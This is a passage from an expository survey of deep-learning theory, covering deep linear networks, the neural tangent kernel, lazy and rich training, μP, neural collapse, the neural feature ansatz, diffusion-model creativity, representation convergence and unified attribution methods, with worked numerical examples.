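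Suppose a network has to learn the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move and the plants have roots. The canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. With a separate input for each item, the modes and their half-way times from 0.001 are:

| Mode | Strength | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.49 |
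| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon, and oak against rose | 1 | 3.45 |

Deep linear networks learn broad categories before narrow ones, as infants tend to. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) uses them to model how people acquire such concepts, and *Neural networks* (2023) lists several other findings from developmental psychology that the networks reproduce qualitatively, including some mistakes that children make as they learn.

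This order may also help explain generalisation. If noise in the data mostly produces weak modes, a network learns the real patterns first, and training can stop before the network fits the noise. Simon and colleagues describe this benefit as a hypothesis, though many nonlinear networks learn simpler functions first.

The aligned starting weights mattered little, since simulations from small random weights came close to the formula. The missing nonlinearity is a more serious limitation, because a deep linear network can't compute exclusive-or. Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed nearly the same curves on their task, but warned that this probably depends on the problem.

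### A network that is linear in its weights

Another simplification keeps the nonlinear functions and treats the network as linear in its weights instead. If the weights θ never move far from their starting values θ₀, then

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f is taken with respect to the weights and stays fixed, so training only has to fit a linear model. The result depends on a single function of two inputs, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, named the neural tangent kernel:

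K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel K measures how much training on one input changes the output for another. Suppose the network starts with an output of 0 everywhere and learns to output 1 for a single example x₁. If K(x₁, x₁) is 4 and K(x, x₁) is 3, the network's output for another input x becomes 3/4. With more examples, the calculation is kernel regression, a standard method in statistics.

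Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the usual theoretical set-up, this approximation becomes exact as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. The set-up multiplies each neuron's contribution to the output by 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in the layer. If every activation changes by 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. With 10,000 neurons, changing each activation by only 0.01 in that direction changes the output by 1.

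This makes it possible to predict test error. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula from statistical physics. The kernel and the inputs define a set of patterns, each with a strength η, and after P examples the model has on average learned this share of a pattern:

Pη / (Pη + κ)

The theory also gives the value of κ, which falls as P grows. If P is 100 and κ is 1, a pattern with strength 0.1 is 91% learned, while one with strength 0.001 is only 9% learned. A task is easy when its answers consist mainly of strong patterns. The theory closely predicted how quickly the error would fall for kernel regression on images, and it explained why telling 0s from 1s takes fewer examples than telling 8s from 9s.

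It also predicts that more data can hurt. In the special case where N patterns are equally strong, let r be P/N and σ² the amount of noise in the labels. Without regularisation, the error is

(1 − r) + σ²r/(1 − r) for r < 1
σ²/(r − 1) for r > 1

With σ² = 0.1, the error rises from 0.6 at r = 0.5 to 1.0 at r = 0.9 (no better than learning nothing), then falls to 0.1 at r = 2. This is double descent again, with the amount of data varying instead of the size of the model. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies the effect in linear models and cites experiments in which Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it in deep networks.

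These formulas are seriously limited. If no activation changes noticeably, the network keeps the features that its random starting weights gave it, and training only finds a new way to combine them. Such a theory can't explain how a cat neuron or a curve of rotating numbers develops. According to Simon and colleagues, it also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. It may still describe fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model, which some recent evidence suggests is nearly linear in the weights.

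### Lazy and rich training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this regime lazy training and showed that it is caused by the scale of the model's output rather than by great width. Almost any model becomes lazy if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number α.

We can see why in the two-weight network. Both weights, v and w, start at 1. The output is α(vw − 1), so it starts at zero, and the target is 1.

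| α | Final product vw | Final value of each weight | Growth of the tangent kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 3.32 | 11-fold |

Both versions fit the target exactly. A large α amplifies tiny changes in the weights, so the weights hardly have to move. With a small α, the weights have to change a lot, which theorists call rich training. Starting with small weights, as in the examples from Saxe's theory, has the same effect as a small α.

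Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment by Chizat's group in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. With α = 0.1, the weights of the 200 neurons grew and gathered around the three directions the smaller network used. With α = 30, the loss also fell but the weights barely moved, so someone looking for the three neurons inside the trained network would not have found them.

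Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks became less accurate on images as their training became lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training probably doesn't explain the success of deep learning. That seems right for networks trained from scratch, so the most complete theory of generalisation describes a kind of training that engineers usually want to avoid.

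An infinitely wide network can avoid lazy training if each neuron's contribution is multiplied by 1/n instead of 1/√n, because changing the output by 1 then requires every activation to change by about 1. Theorists can then describe how the neurons change as a population, without tracking each one.

### Tuning a small model for a large one

The same reasoning has helped engineers with the learning rate, the step size η in the update rule. They have to tune it by trial and error, which is very expensive for a large model, and the best value for a small model is normally wrong for a wide one. Suppose a neuron has n inputs of about 1, and one training step moves each of its weights by η in the direction that raises its total. The total then rises by about nη. With η = 0.001, that is 0.1 for 100 inputs but 10 for 10,000.

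In this example, dividing the learning rate by the width would keep the change the same. In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out the general rule, called μP (maximal update parameterisation). It writes the learning rate as

η = η₀ · widthᶜ

and sets the exponent c for each kind of layer, with similar rules for the starting weights. They found that every sensible choice of exponents leads to either lazy or rich behaviour in the limit of infinite width, and μP is the choice that lets features change throughout the network. Engineers can therefore tune η₀ on a small model and use it for a large one. In tests on transformers of different widths, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the standard rules but stayed nearly constant under μP.

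This is some of the best evidence that the theory captures something real, since it led to a procedure that saves money on models far too complicated to solve. But the proof applies to infinite width, and Simon and colleagues note that it doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well on real models, whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples.

### Solving nonlinear networks

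Deep linear networks compute only linear functions of their input, and the features of lazy networks barely change during training. Theorists would like to solve nonlinear networks that learn features. Suppose the target is the square of one weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. A rich network can find that sum by learning 1,000 weights. A lazy network whose kernel favours no direction in effect has to learn a separate coefficient for each of the 500,500 products of two inputs. For several targets of this kind, theorists have proved that networks that learn features need fewer examples than kernel methods.

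In 2025 several groups found exact descriptions of two-layer networks whose neurons square their totals, including how training proceeds and how the error falls with more data or neurons. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) treats training in two-layer networks with very small starting weights as an alternation between two phases. In the first, inactive neurons slowly turn towards the direction in which they could reduce the error most. When one of them becomes active, the second phase begins, in which the active neurons quickly reduce the error, and then the cycle repeats. This explains the long plateaus and sudden drops in such networks' training curves. For modular addition with squaring neurons, it also predicts that the network learns its waves one at a time, so theory has begun to explain how circuits like the one Nanda's group traced form.

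*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies ReLU networks, in which the active neurons together compute a linear function for any given input. The paper therefore treats a ReLU network as a set of deep linear networks that share neurons, with gates that determine which of them are on. In the tasks it studies, sharing neurons between contexts speeds up learning and produces neurons with a structured mixture of roles. This suggests that neurons may become polysemantic because sharing them speeds up training, and not only because there are too few of them.

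Depth is harder to analyse because in rich training the activations passing forward and the gradients passing backward both keep changing, so theorists can't ignore how they affect each other, as they can in lazy training. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) proposes equations for both together in the limit of infinite depth. *Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (2026) studies networks whose layers merge into a continuous flow, and gives an exact solution for the training of a large class of them when the number of dimensions is very large. It still calls the training of deeper networks on complex data an open challenge.

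Researchers also continue to study shallow networks. *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (October 2026) offers a differential equation for how they learn simple functions. *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks* (Corti, 2025) calculates signs of feature learning when the width and the amount of data grow together. Corti notes that researchers still disagree about what feature learning means. These results are exact, but each depends on its own assumptions about the network and the data, and Simon and colleagues know of no framework that unites them.

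### Questions about one trained model

Most of these theories predict averages, such as the typical error over many possible training sets, but someone with a particular trained model usually wants to know how that model will behave. For example, Pomerleau could not have predicted ALVINN's failure at the bridge from a correct formula for its average error on ordinary roads.

The theory of deep linear networks also doesn't determine what any single neuron does. It predicts when the network will learn to distinguish animals from plants, but rotating the hidden layer, as in the test by Bau and colleagues, changes neither the outputs nor the learning times. The distinction might therefore have its own neuron or be spread over all of them. Similarly, in the two-weight network with s = 3, the weights may end up at √3 and √3 or at −√3 and −√3, depending on their starting values.

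If a lazy network's output starts at zero, each of its predictions is a weighted sum of K(x, xᵢ) over the training examples. This makes the network easier to explain in one respect, because one can calculate how much each example contributed. Researchers have adapted this idea to estimate which training data influenced a real model's output, but these estimates do not show the steps by which the model used the data.

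No current theory lets researchers determine from a language model's weights which features it has learned, which circuit produces the answer to a given question, or whether some rare prompt will make it behave differently. Simon and colleagues say that a mathematical theory of training will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. Nobody can yet write an equation for "cat" in terms of pixels, so it is hard to predict from theory which neuron will detect cats.

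## Can theory predict what a trained network represents?

Several theories predict properties of a trained network that are coarser than what a single neuron detects. These include how the network arranges its categories, which inputs its first layer weights most heavily, and what image it will generate from a given patch of noise. The theories differ in how much information about the trained network they require.

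### Filters that nobody trained

Stéphane Mallat's scattering networks need no training data for their filters. Mallat, working with Joan Bruna and others from about 2010, replaced the learned weights of a convolutional network with wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of various sizes and orientations. The network applies a wavelet ψ₁ across the image x, takes absolute values, does the same with a second wavelet, and averages the result over a region:

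x → |x ∗ ψ₁| → ||x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂| → average

Averaging makes the output insensitive to small shifts, but on its own it throws away too much. The absolute values get some of the lost detail back, as three rows of four pixels show (the last pixel counts as a neighbour of the first):

| Row | Average | Average absolute difference between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 0 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 1 1 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
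| 1 0 1 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The second row is the first one shifted, and both measures give the same result for these two rows. Only the differences distinguish the third row from the first two. Without the absolute value, the differences in every row would average to zero.

Mallat proved that the output of a network with fixed wavelet filters hardly changes when the image shifts a little, and changes only slightly when the image is slightly stretched or bent. We can therefore explain a good deal about convolutional networks without referring to training, including their tolerance of small distortions and their need for a nonlinear function between filters. In 2013 Bruna and Mallat combined fixed filters with a simple classifier and misread 0.43% of handwritten digits in a standard test, about the same error rate as trained networks at the time.

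Learned filters do better than fixed ones on photographs of many kinds of object. In 2020 John Zarka, Mallat and colleagues reported that a classifier using fixed scattering outputs got about 42% of ImageNet pictures right on its first guess, compared with about 56% for AlexNet. Adding one learned dictionary raised the scattering classifier's accuracy to about 63%. A year later Zarka, Florentin Guth and Mallat matched ResNet-18, a more modern network, by keeping the wavelets and learning only how to combine their outputs at each position. This suggests that training matters less for finding edges and textures than for learning which combinations of them distinguish a husky from a wolf, and wavelet theory can't predict those combinations.

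### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a general answer to what a good representation should keep. Let X be the input, Y the right answer and T the representation. The mutual information I(X;T) measures, in bits, how much knowing T reduces uncertainty about X. The best T, on their account, minimises

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The representation should record as little as possible about the input X while keeping what helps predict the answer Y, and β sets the trade-off between these two goals. Suppose X is a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, all equally likely, and Y is "animal" or "plant".

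| What T records | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the four it is | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Animal or plant | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed that deep networks find such representations by themselves. They trained small networks on inputs of 12 binary digits and estimated both quantities for each layer throughout training. Both rose during a short first phase, and then I(X;T) fell during a much longer second one. They called this fall compression, attributed it to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, and thought it explained why networks generalise.

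The trouble is in the measurement. If a network gives every input a different list of activations, T identifies X exactly, and I(X;T) can't fall. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby got a changing number because they sorted activations into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal. Their neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function that flattens out at −1 and 1. Here is one such neuron with inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and bins 0.1 wide:

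| Weight | Activations | Measured information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0 bits |
| 0.15 | 0.15, 0.29, 0.42, 0.54 | 2 bits |
| 3 | all above 0.99 | 0 bits |

The measured information rises and then falls only because the weight grows. With ReLU, a weight of 3 gives outputs of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the measured information stays at 2 bits.

Andrew Saxe, Yamini Bansal and colleagues made this argument in 2018 and backed it with experiments. Their ReLU networks mostly showed no compression but could still generalise. Their tanh networks compressed even when the researchers removed the randomness from training by using all the examples at every step. Tishby's side replied that the estimates for ReLU were poor, and in 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues found compression in some ReLU networks, but not all, using bins that adapt to the activations. Compression can't be necessary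 for generalisation, though, because Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues had already built an accurate image classifier that discards nothing until the final step, since its layers can be run exactly backwards up to that point. It was about as accurate on ImageNet as a comparable ordinary network.

Less of the theory survives than Tishby hoped. In 2023 Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved that limiting the information in a representation is one way to limit the error on new data, but not the only way. Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues had already added noise to the activations, which makes the mutual information well defined, and traced compression to clustering, in which inputs of the same class move close together. Researchers can measure clustering directly, without estimating information.

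### Neural collapse

In 2020 Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho described an extreme form of clustering in classifiers, which they named neural collapse. They continued training image classifiers that no longer made mistakes on the training set. In the last hidden layer, the activations for training images of the same class moved towards their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, became equal in length and separated by equal angles.

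The angle depends only on the number of classes, K. Let v₁ to v_K be the class averages, scaled to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between any two. They add up to zero because we measure from the centre, so

0 = ‖v₁ + … + v_K‖² = K + K(K − 1)c, and c = −1/(K − 1)

For K = 3 the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120 degrees, the same arrangement as the three overlapping features in the toy model of superposition. For K = 10 the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees.

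Simon and colleagues cite later work that explains this as the lowest-energy arrangement under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with a small penalty on large weights. The classes also need about equal numbers of examples, because the averages for rare classes can merge when the numbers are very unequal, as Cong Fang and colleagues showed in 2021. The arrangement needs at least K − 1 dimensions for K classes, so a language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens using lists of a few thousand numbers cannot form it exactly.

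The predicted arrangement also contains no information about what the classes are, since "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "lorry" in a fully collapsed layer. The proofs typically ignore the images and treat the last layer's activations as free to take any values. A network that has memorised random labels can therefore collapse too, so collapse on the training set is not evidence that the network has learned anything useful.

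Any information the network has learned about cats must be in the earlier layers, where the theory is much vaguer. Simon and colleagues report that the classes separate progressively from layer to layer, often in a regular way. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su found in 2023 that each layer reduces the spread within classes, relative to the distances between classes, by roughly the same factor. If the factor were one half, seven layers would reduce the ratio to 1/128 of its original value. This law describes how fast the classes separate, but not which properties of the image the network uses to separate them. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) proposes a mechanism for the deeper layers, based on a quantity that depends on those properties.

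### Weights that follow gradients

That quantity comes from a conjecture about which inputs a layer's weights emphasise. Take the gradient of a network's output f with respect to its input, ∇f(x), as in the first heat maps. Multiplying every entry by every other gives a table, the outer product. Averaging the tables over the training examples gives

G = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

A diagonal entry of G measures how sensitive the output is to one input, and the other entries measure whether the output tends to respond to two inputs together. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at a formula) holds that after training

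W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ G^α

for some power α. W₁ holds the first-layer weights, and the diagonal of W₁ᵀW₁ adds up the squared weights on each input. Similar statements apply to later layers, with that layer's input in place of x.

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) tested this on 121 classification tasks with tabular data. In networks with five hidden layers, the median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. It was at least 0.97 for the first layers of networks that classified photographs of faces, for example by whether the person was smiling or wearing a necktie.

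The ansatz predicts that a network will strengthen whatever cue affects its output most, whether or not that cue is relevant. One of the networks detected lipstick with 90.8% accuracy, but both sides of the formula highlighted the eyes. Accuracy fell by only 3.7% when Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, but by 27.2%, to slightly better than chance, when they replaced the eyes. Someone who knew only G could have found this fault, and G can be estimated from the network's outputs without examining its internals.

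They also used the formula to let kernel machines learn their features, which are normally fixed, as in lazy networks. The method fits the kernel machine, computes G, uses it to reweight the inputs, and repeats. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues ran it on 120 tabular datasets in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025), raising average accuracy from 83.7% to 85.1%. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) found that the method can also learn modular addition, succeeding on new pairs after the same long delay as Nanda's transformer. The delay therefore isn't peculiar to neural networks.

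Still, the ansatz explains less than the correlations suggest. One has to train the network before computing G, so the formula relates two properties of a finished network and doesn't predict either from the data. Part of the agreement is also automatic. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = W₁ᵀg(x), where g is the gradient with respect to the first layer's totals, and therefore

G = W₁ᵀMW₁, where M = average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ

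Both sides of the ansatz are zero for an input with no weights, whatever the network has learned. The ansatz's substantive claim is about M, namely that the later layers don't distort the pattern too much.

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) proved in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the claim holds exactly, with α = 1/L, for deep linear networks with L layers if the starting weights of neighbouring layers are balanced. In the two-weight network with a target of 3, for example, both weights end at √3, so the squared first weight is 3. The gradient is 3, so G is 9, and 9^(1/2) is also 3. A penalty on large weights makes unbalanced networks approach the same result.

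With ReLU the ansatz can fail even when the network is perfect. Tansley and colleagues give the function ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), with inputs that are equally often positive and negative. Two neurons compute it, each reading one input:

```
W₁ᵀW₁ = | 1  0 |        G = ¼ | 2  1 |
        | 0  1 |              | 1  2 |
```

G has off-diagonal entries because both inputs affect the output whenever both are positive, and no power of G removes these entries. Adding a third neuron whose input is x₁ + x₂ and whose output weight is zero makes the formula hold exactly with α = 1. That neuron does not affect the output, so agreement with the ansatz is poor evidence about how the network computes its answer.

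Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the guess with a theorem. When training with a penalty λ on squared weights has settled, the gradient of the whole loss is zero, and rearranging that condition gives, for any layer,

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ ∇ℓᵢ hᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for example i, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. Suppose a single weight w is trained to map an input of 1 to an output of 1, with a loss of ½(w − 1)² and λ = 0.25. Training settles at w = 0.8. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. Dividing its magnitude by λ gives 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, which equals w².

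On networks trained on digits and small photographs, this formula generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also showed that, for a certain class of kernels, the two formulas have nearly the same terms, which helps explain why the ansatz usually works. They constructed other cases where the ansatz fails badly. Their theorem holds at every point where training could settle, but it can't be used to predict which of those points a particular network will reach. Simon and colleagues count it among the "only partial" explanations of the ansatz.

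### Predicting the picture

One theory does predict what images individual trained diffusion models will produce. These networks learn to estimate original images from copies with noise added. To make a new image, they start from pure noise and remove a little at a time.

The puzzle is why the images are new. Leaving out a rescaling, the best possible estimate of the original behind a noisy image y is a weighted average of the training images xᵢ:

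estimate = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ is the amount of noise. Suppose an "image" is one pixel, the training set contains 0 and 1, and y is 0.6. With σ = 1 the weights are 0.48 and 0.52. With σ = 0.1 the second is above 0.9999. As the noise disappears, one training image takes over, so a perfectly trained model could only copy.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute the originality to two constraints that keep a convolutional network from computing this average. Locality means each pixel's estimate depends only on a patch around it. Equivariance means the network applies the same rule at every position. The best estimate they derived under both constraints has the same form, but it compares the patch around a pixel with every patch of every training image and averages the patches' central pixels. Different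 parts of the picture can then follow different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches.

Their simplest example has two training images, one black and one white, and patches of three by three pixels. Every pixel in a finished picture must be black or white and match the majority of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, because six of the nine pixels in every patch have the central pixel's colour, but stripes one pixel wide don't. Even this training set therefore allows a huge number of new pictures.

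Kamb and Ganguli gave the same noise to their formula and to trained networks, then compared the resulting images pixel by pixel. An r² of 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the match for the formula that only copies.

| Network | Median r², theory | Median r², copying |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, four datasets | 0.94–0.96 | 0.42–0.68 |
| UNets, four datasets | 0.89–0.93 | 0.41–0.80 |
| UNet with attention, small photographs | 0.77 | 0.48 |
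| ResNet whose image edges wrap round, digits | 0.77 | 0.15 |

ResNets and UNets are both convolutional designs. A version of the theory without equivariance best matched the UNet trained on faces, probably because eyes and mouths appear in much the same place in every picture and a UNet can use enough of the image to determine a pixel's position.

The theory even reproduces the networks' mistakes. Both the formula and networks trained on pictures of clothing sometimes made trousers with three legs. In the last stages of generation, the patches are less than about five pixels across, so one part of the picture develops into a leg regardless of how many legs are elsewhere.

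This is the strongest match between theory and individual outputs in the field, but Kamb and Ganguli had to measure the patch size at each stage from trained networks, and their formula predicts the image without showing how the hidden neurons compute it. Most of the images were only 32 by 32 pixels. The theory also assumes locality, which attention violates by letting distant parts of a picture affect each other. The network with attention often produced a coherent object where the theory predicted a mosaic. Most modern image generators use attention, so the theory leaves out much of what makes their pictures sensible. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the approach to models in which the noise replaces values at random instead of blurring them, but it also relies on local patches.

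Researchers also disagree about where the locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, found similar locality in the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure. They trace it to correlations between pixels in the training images. A formula they built on this idea matched a trained network better than earlier formulas did.

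Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, think neither account is enough. They trained variants of one UNet on the same 1,000 photographs of faces. The variant with three pooling layers made new and fairly realistic faces, the one with four mostly copied the training set, and the one with two made badly distorted faces. Data statistics alone can't explain these differences, because the data were the same every time. Using fewer channels blurred the faces, although each pixel still depended on an equally large region, so the size of that region can't explain the blurring. The experiment is small, but it suggests that any theory would need a fairly detailed description of a network's architecture to predict its images.

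### Do capable models converge?

If different networks end up with similar representations, a theory might not need the details of any one of them. In 1987 Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that versions of NETtalk with different weights grouped sounds in nearly the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola made a much stronger claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learned from images and another from text.

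Their main test used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions in a language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. Unrelated models would share about 1% (10/1,023) by chance. The overlap was larger for better language models, but the highest scores were only about 16%, and Huh and his co-authors said they didn't know whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement.

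*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of the evidence for the hypothesis was an effect of model size. Many similarity measures give a positive score to unrelated representations, and the score rises with the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples. In this test, some models had eight times as many dimensions as there were pictures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances to get a high score by luck.

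To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times, so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score s using a threshold τ that few of the shuffled scores exceed:

calibrated score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely each kind of similarity followed the ability of the language model:

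| Measure | Compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall arrangement | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall arrangement | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are close | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Better models therefore match more closely in which things they represent as alike, but there is little evidence that they match in the overall arrangement, or even in the distances between close neighbours. Nearest neighbours can be the same when distances differ, as with points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and points at 0, 1 and 100. Gröger and colleagues call their weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, and found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models.

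Even the agreement about neighbours may be fairly coarse. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a finding by Koepke and colleagues that the overlap between vision and language models falls sharply on larger collections if the number of neighbours stays fixed, but holds steady if that number grows in proportion to the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1%, and two models may overlap on those just by grouping dogs with dogs. Ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%, so overlapping on those would require both models to make much finer distinctions in the same way.

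Convergence could also come from large models learning from overlapping data with similar objectives, rather than from a shared reality. Even if two models both represent huskies as close to wolves, we still don't know whether either of them relies on the snow.

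## What separates the partial theories from one theory of explanation?

Researchers have shown that many attribution methods are versions of the same few procedures, and some theorists hope to turn the study of training into a mathematical science like physics. Nobody has combined these two lines of work into a theory that derives what a network's parts mean from the rule used to train it. Some researchers doubt that such a theory could be short enough to be useful.

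### One recipe for many methods

In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 explanation methods work by removing inputs. Three choices define each method: how to remove an input, what to measure, and how to turn the measurements into scores.

| Method | Replaces the input with | Measures | Scores inputs by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeiler and Fergus's square | A fixed value | One prediction | Removing one part at a time |
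| LIME for images | A fixed value | One prediction | Fitting a linear model |
| KernelSHAP | Values from other examples | One prediction | Shapley values |
| Permutation test | Values from other examples | Error over a dataset | Removing one input at a time |

A permutation test shuffles one column of a table, such as income, and measures how much the model's error rises. Choices of different kinds can be combined freely, so Covert and colleagues recombined them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

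The framework makes it easier to see why two methods disagree, but it doesn't show which is right. Covert and colleagues recommend replacing an input only with values that fit the remaining inputs, because they think no other approach is consistent with the rules of probability. This conditional approach can give ethnicity a score even in a network that doesn't use it.

Gradient methods remove nothing, so this framework leaves them out. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, cover both kinds by treating eight methods as ways of fitting a simple model g to the network f near one input:

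g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g, z)]

Here z is an altered version of the input, E is the average over all the alterations a method uses, and ℓ measures how badly g matches the network's outputs or gradients. Plain gradients use only tiny alterations, SmoothGrad uses larger random ones, and integrated gradients use all the points between the baseline and the input. LIME and KernelSHAP use versions of the input with parts missing.

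For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the plain gradient is 2. Integrated gradients average the slope between a baseline of 0 and the input. The slope rises from 0 to 2 over that range, so the average is 1. Each number is the best slope for the inputs its method considers, which are those very close to 1 for the plain gradient and those from 0 to 1 for integrated gradients.

Han and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Unless the network is as simple as the explanation, any explanation that fits one set of altered inputs well will fit some other set badly. In the example, every straight line is off by at least 0.5 somewhere between 0 and 2. Anyone asking for the best explanation therefore has to specify which inputs it should cover.

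*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a user learns about a model from such an explanation. It concludes that common methods are uninformative unless the user already knows that the model is fairly simple or stable, a discouraging result like the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. It also conjectures that only simple models can have useful explanations of this kind for all their inputs.

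The framework of Han and colleagues doesn't cover Grad-CAM or guided backpropagation. It also covers only the scoring of inputs, but researchers use the same techniques to score training examples and a model's internal parts, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*.

| Technique | Inputs | Training examples | Internal parts |
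|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one thing | Covering pixels | Leaving out an example and retraining | Ablation |
| Shapley values | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

The difficulties also carry over to training examples. If two examples are nearly identical, leaving out just one may change nothing, just as removing one problem didn't help the first bank's loan applicant. Exact Shapley values for 1,000 training examples would require training 2¹⁰⁰⁰ networks.

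Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that function approximation might unify all three columns. They acknowledge that their three families of techniques leave out sparse autoencoders, which matters because people use these to find out what a network represents, and a score can't show that. For example, the hand-made exclusive-or network computes h1 − 2·h2 = 2 − 2 = 0 on the input (1,1). Deleting h1 lowers the output to −2 and deleting h2 raises it to 2, so the neurons score 2 and −2. Both scores are correct, but nobody could learn from them that h1 counts the inputs.

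### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues propose a much broader theory, which they call learning mechanics. Just as mechanics in physics explains how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics would explain how gradients move a network through the space of its possible weights.

Researchers who seek a single theory want it to start from the training rule, without permanent assumptions about what a trained network looks like. It should make quantitative predictions that simple experiments can refute, and describe training, internal representations and final weights together. They also want it to be intuitive, useful to engineers, and explicit about where it stops applying. They don't want it to describe everything, because it would then be as complex as the networks it explains.

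Current theory is far from meeting these standards. For example, the loss of a language model falls in a regular way as the number of weights N increases:

L(N) = L∞ + aN^(−α)

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. One part of the loss, L∞, remains at any size, and the rest shrinks in proportion to N^−α, where N is the model's size. If α is 0.1, a model ten times larger has about 21% less of this reducible loss. Engineers use scaling laws to plan expensive training runs, but they have to measure α by training smaller models first. No theory reliably predicts α for realistic networks and data.

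Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals to psychology. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku can make up an answer about a name it half recognises. Researchers taking the psychological approach can measure how often this happens, while those taking the biological approach can find the features for familiar names that switch off the model's default of declining to answer. Those taking the physics approach would have to explain why training produced that arrangement, which nobody can do yet.

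*Quick Paper Review*, a blog post on the paper by Simon and colleagues, finds the case for some such theory stronger than the case for its usefulness. Its author says that deep-learning engineers have not found this work useful for large language models. Even the rule for transferring learning rates from small models to large ones, probably the theory's best practical result, can be found by experiment or with a toy model. The author also objects that learning mechanics doesn't aim to discover the algorithm inside any particular network, and so would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded. Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit, which is why they want to work with mechanistic interpretability.

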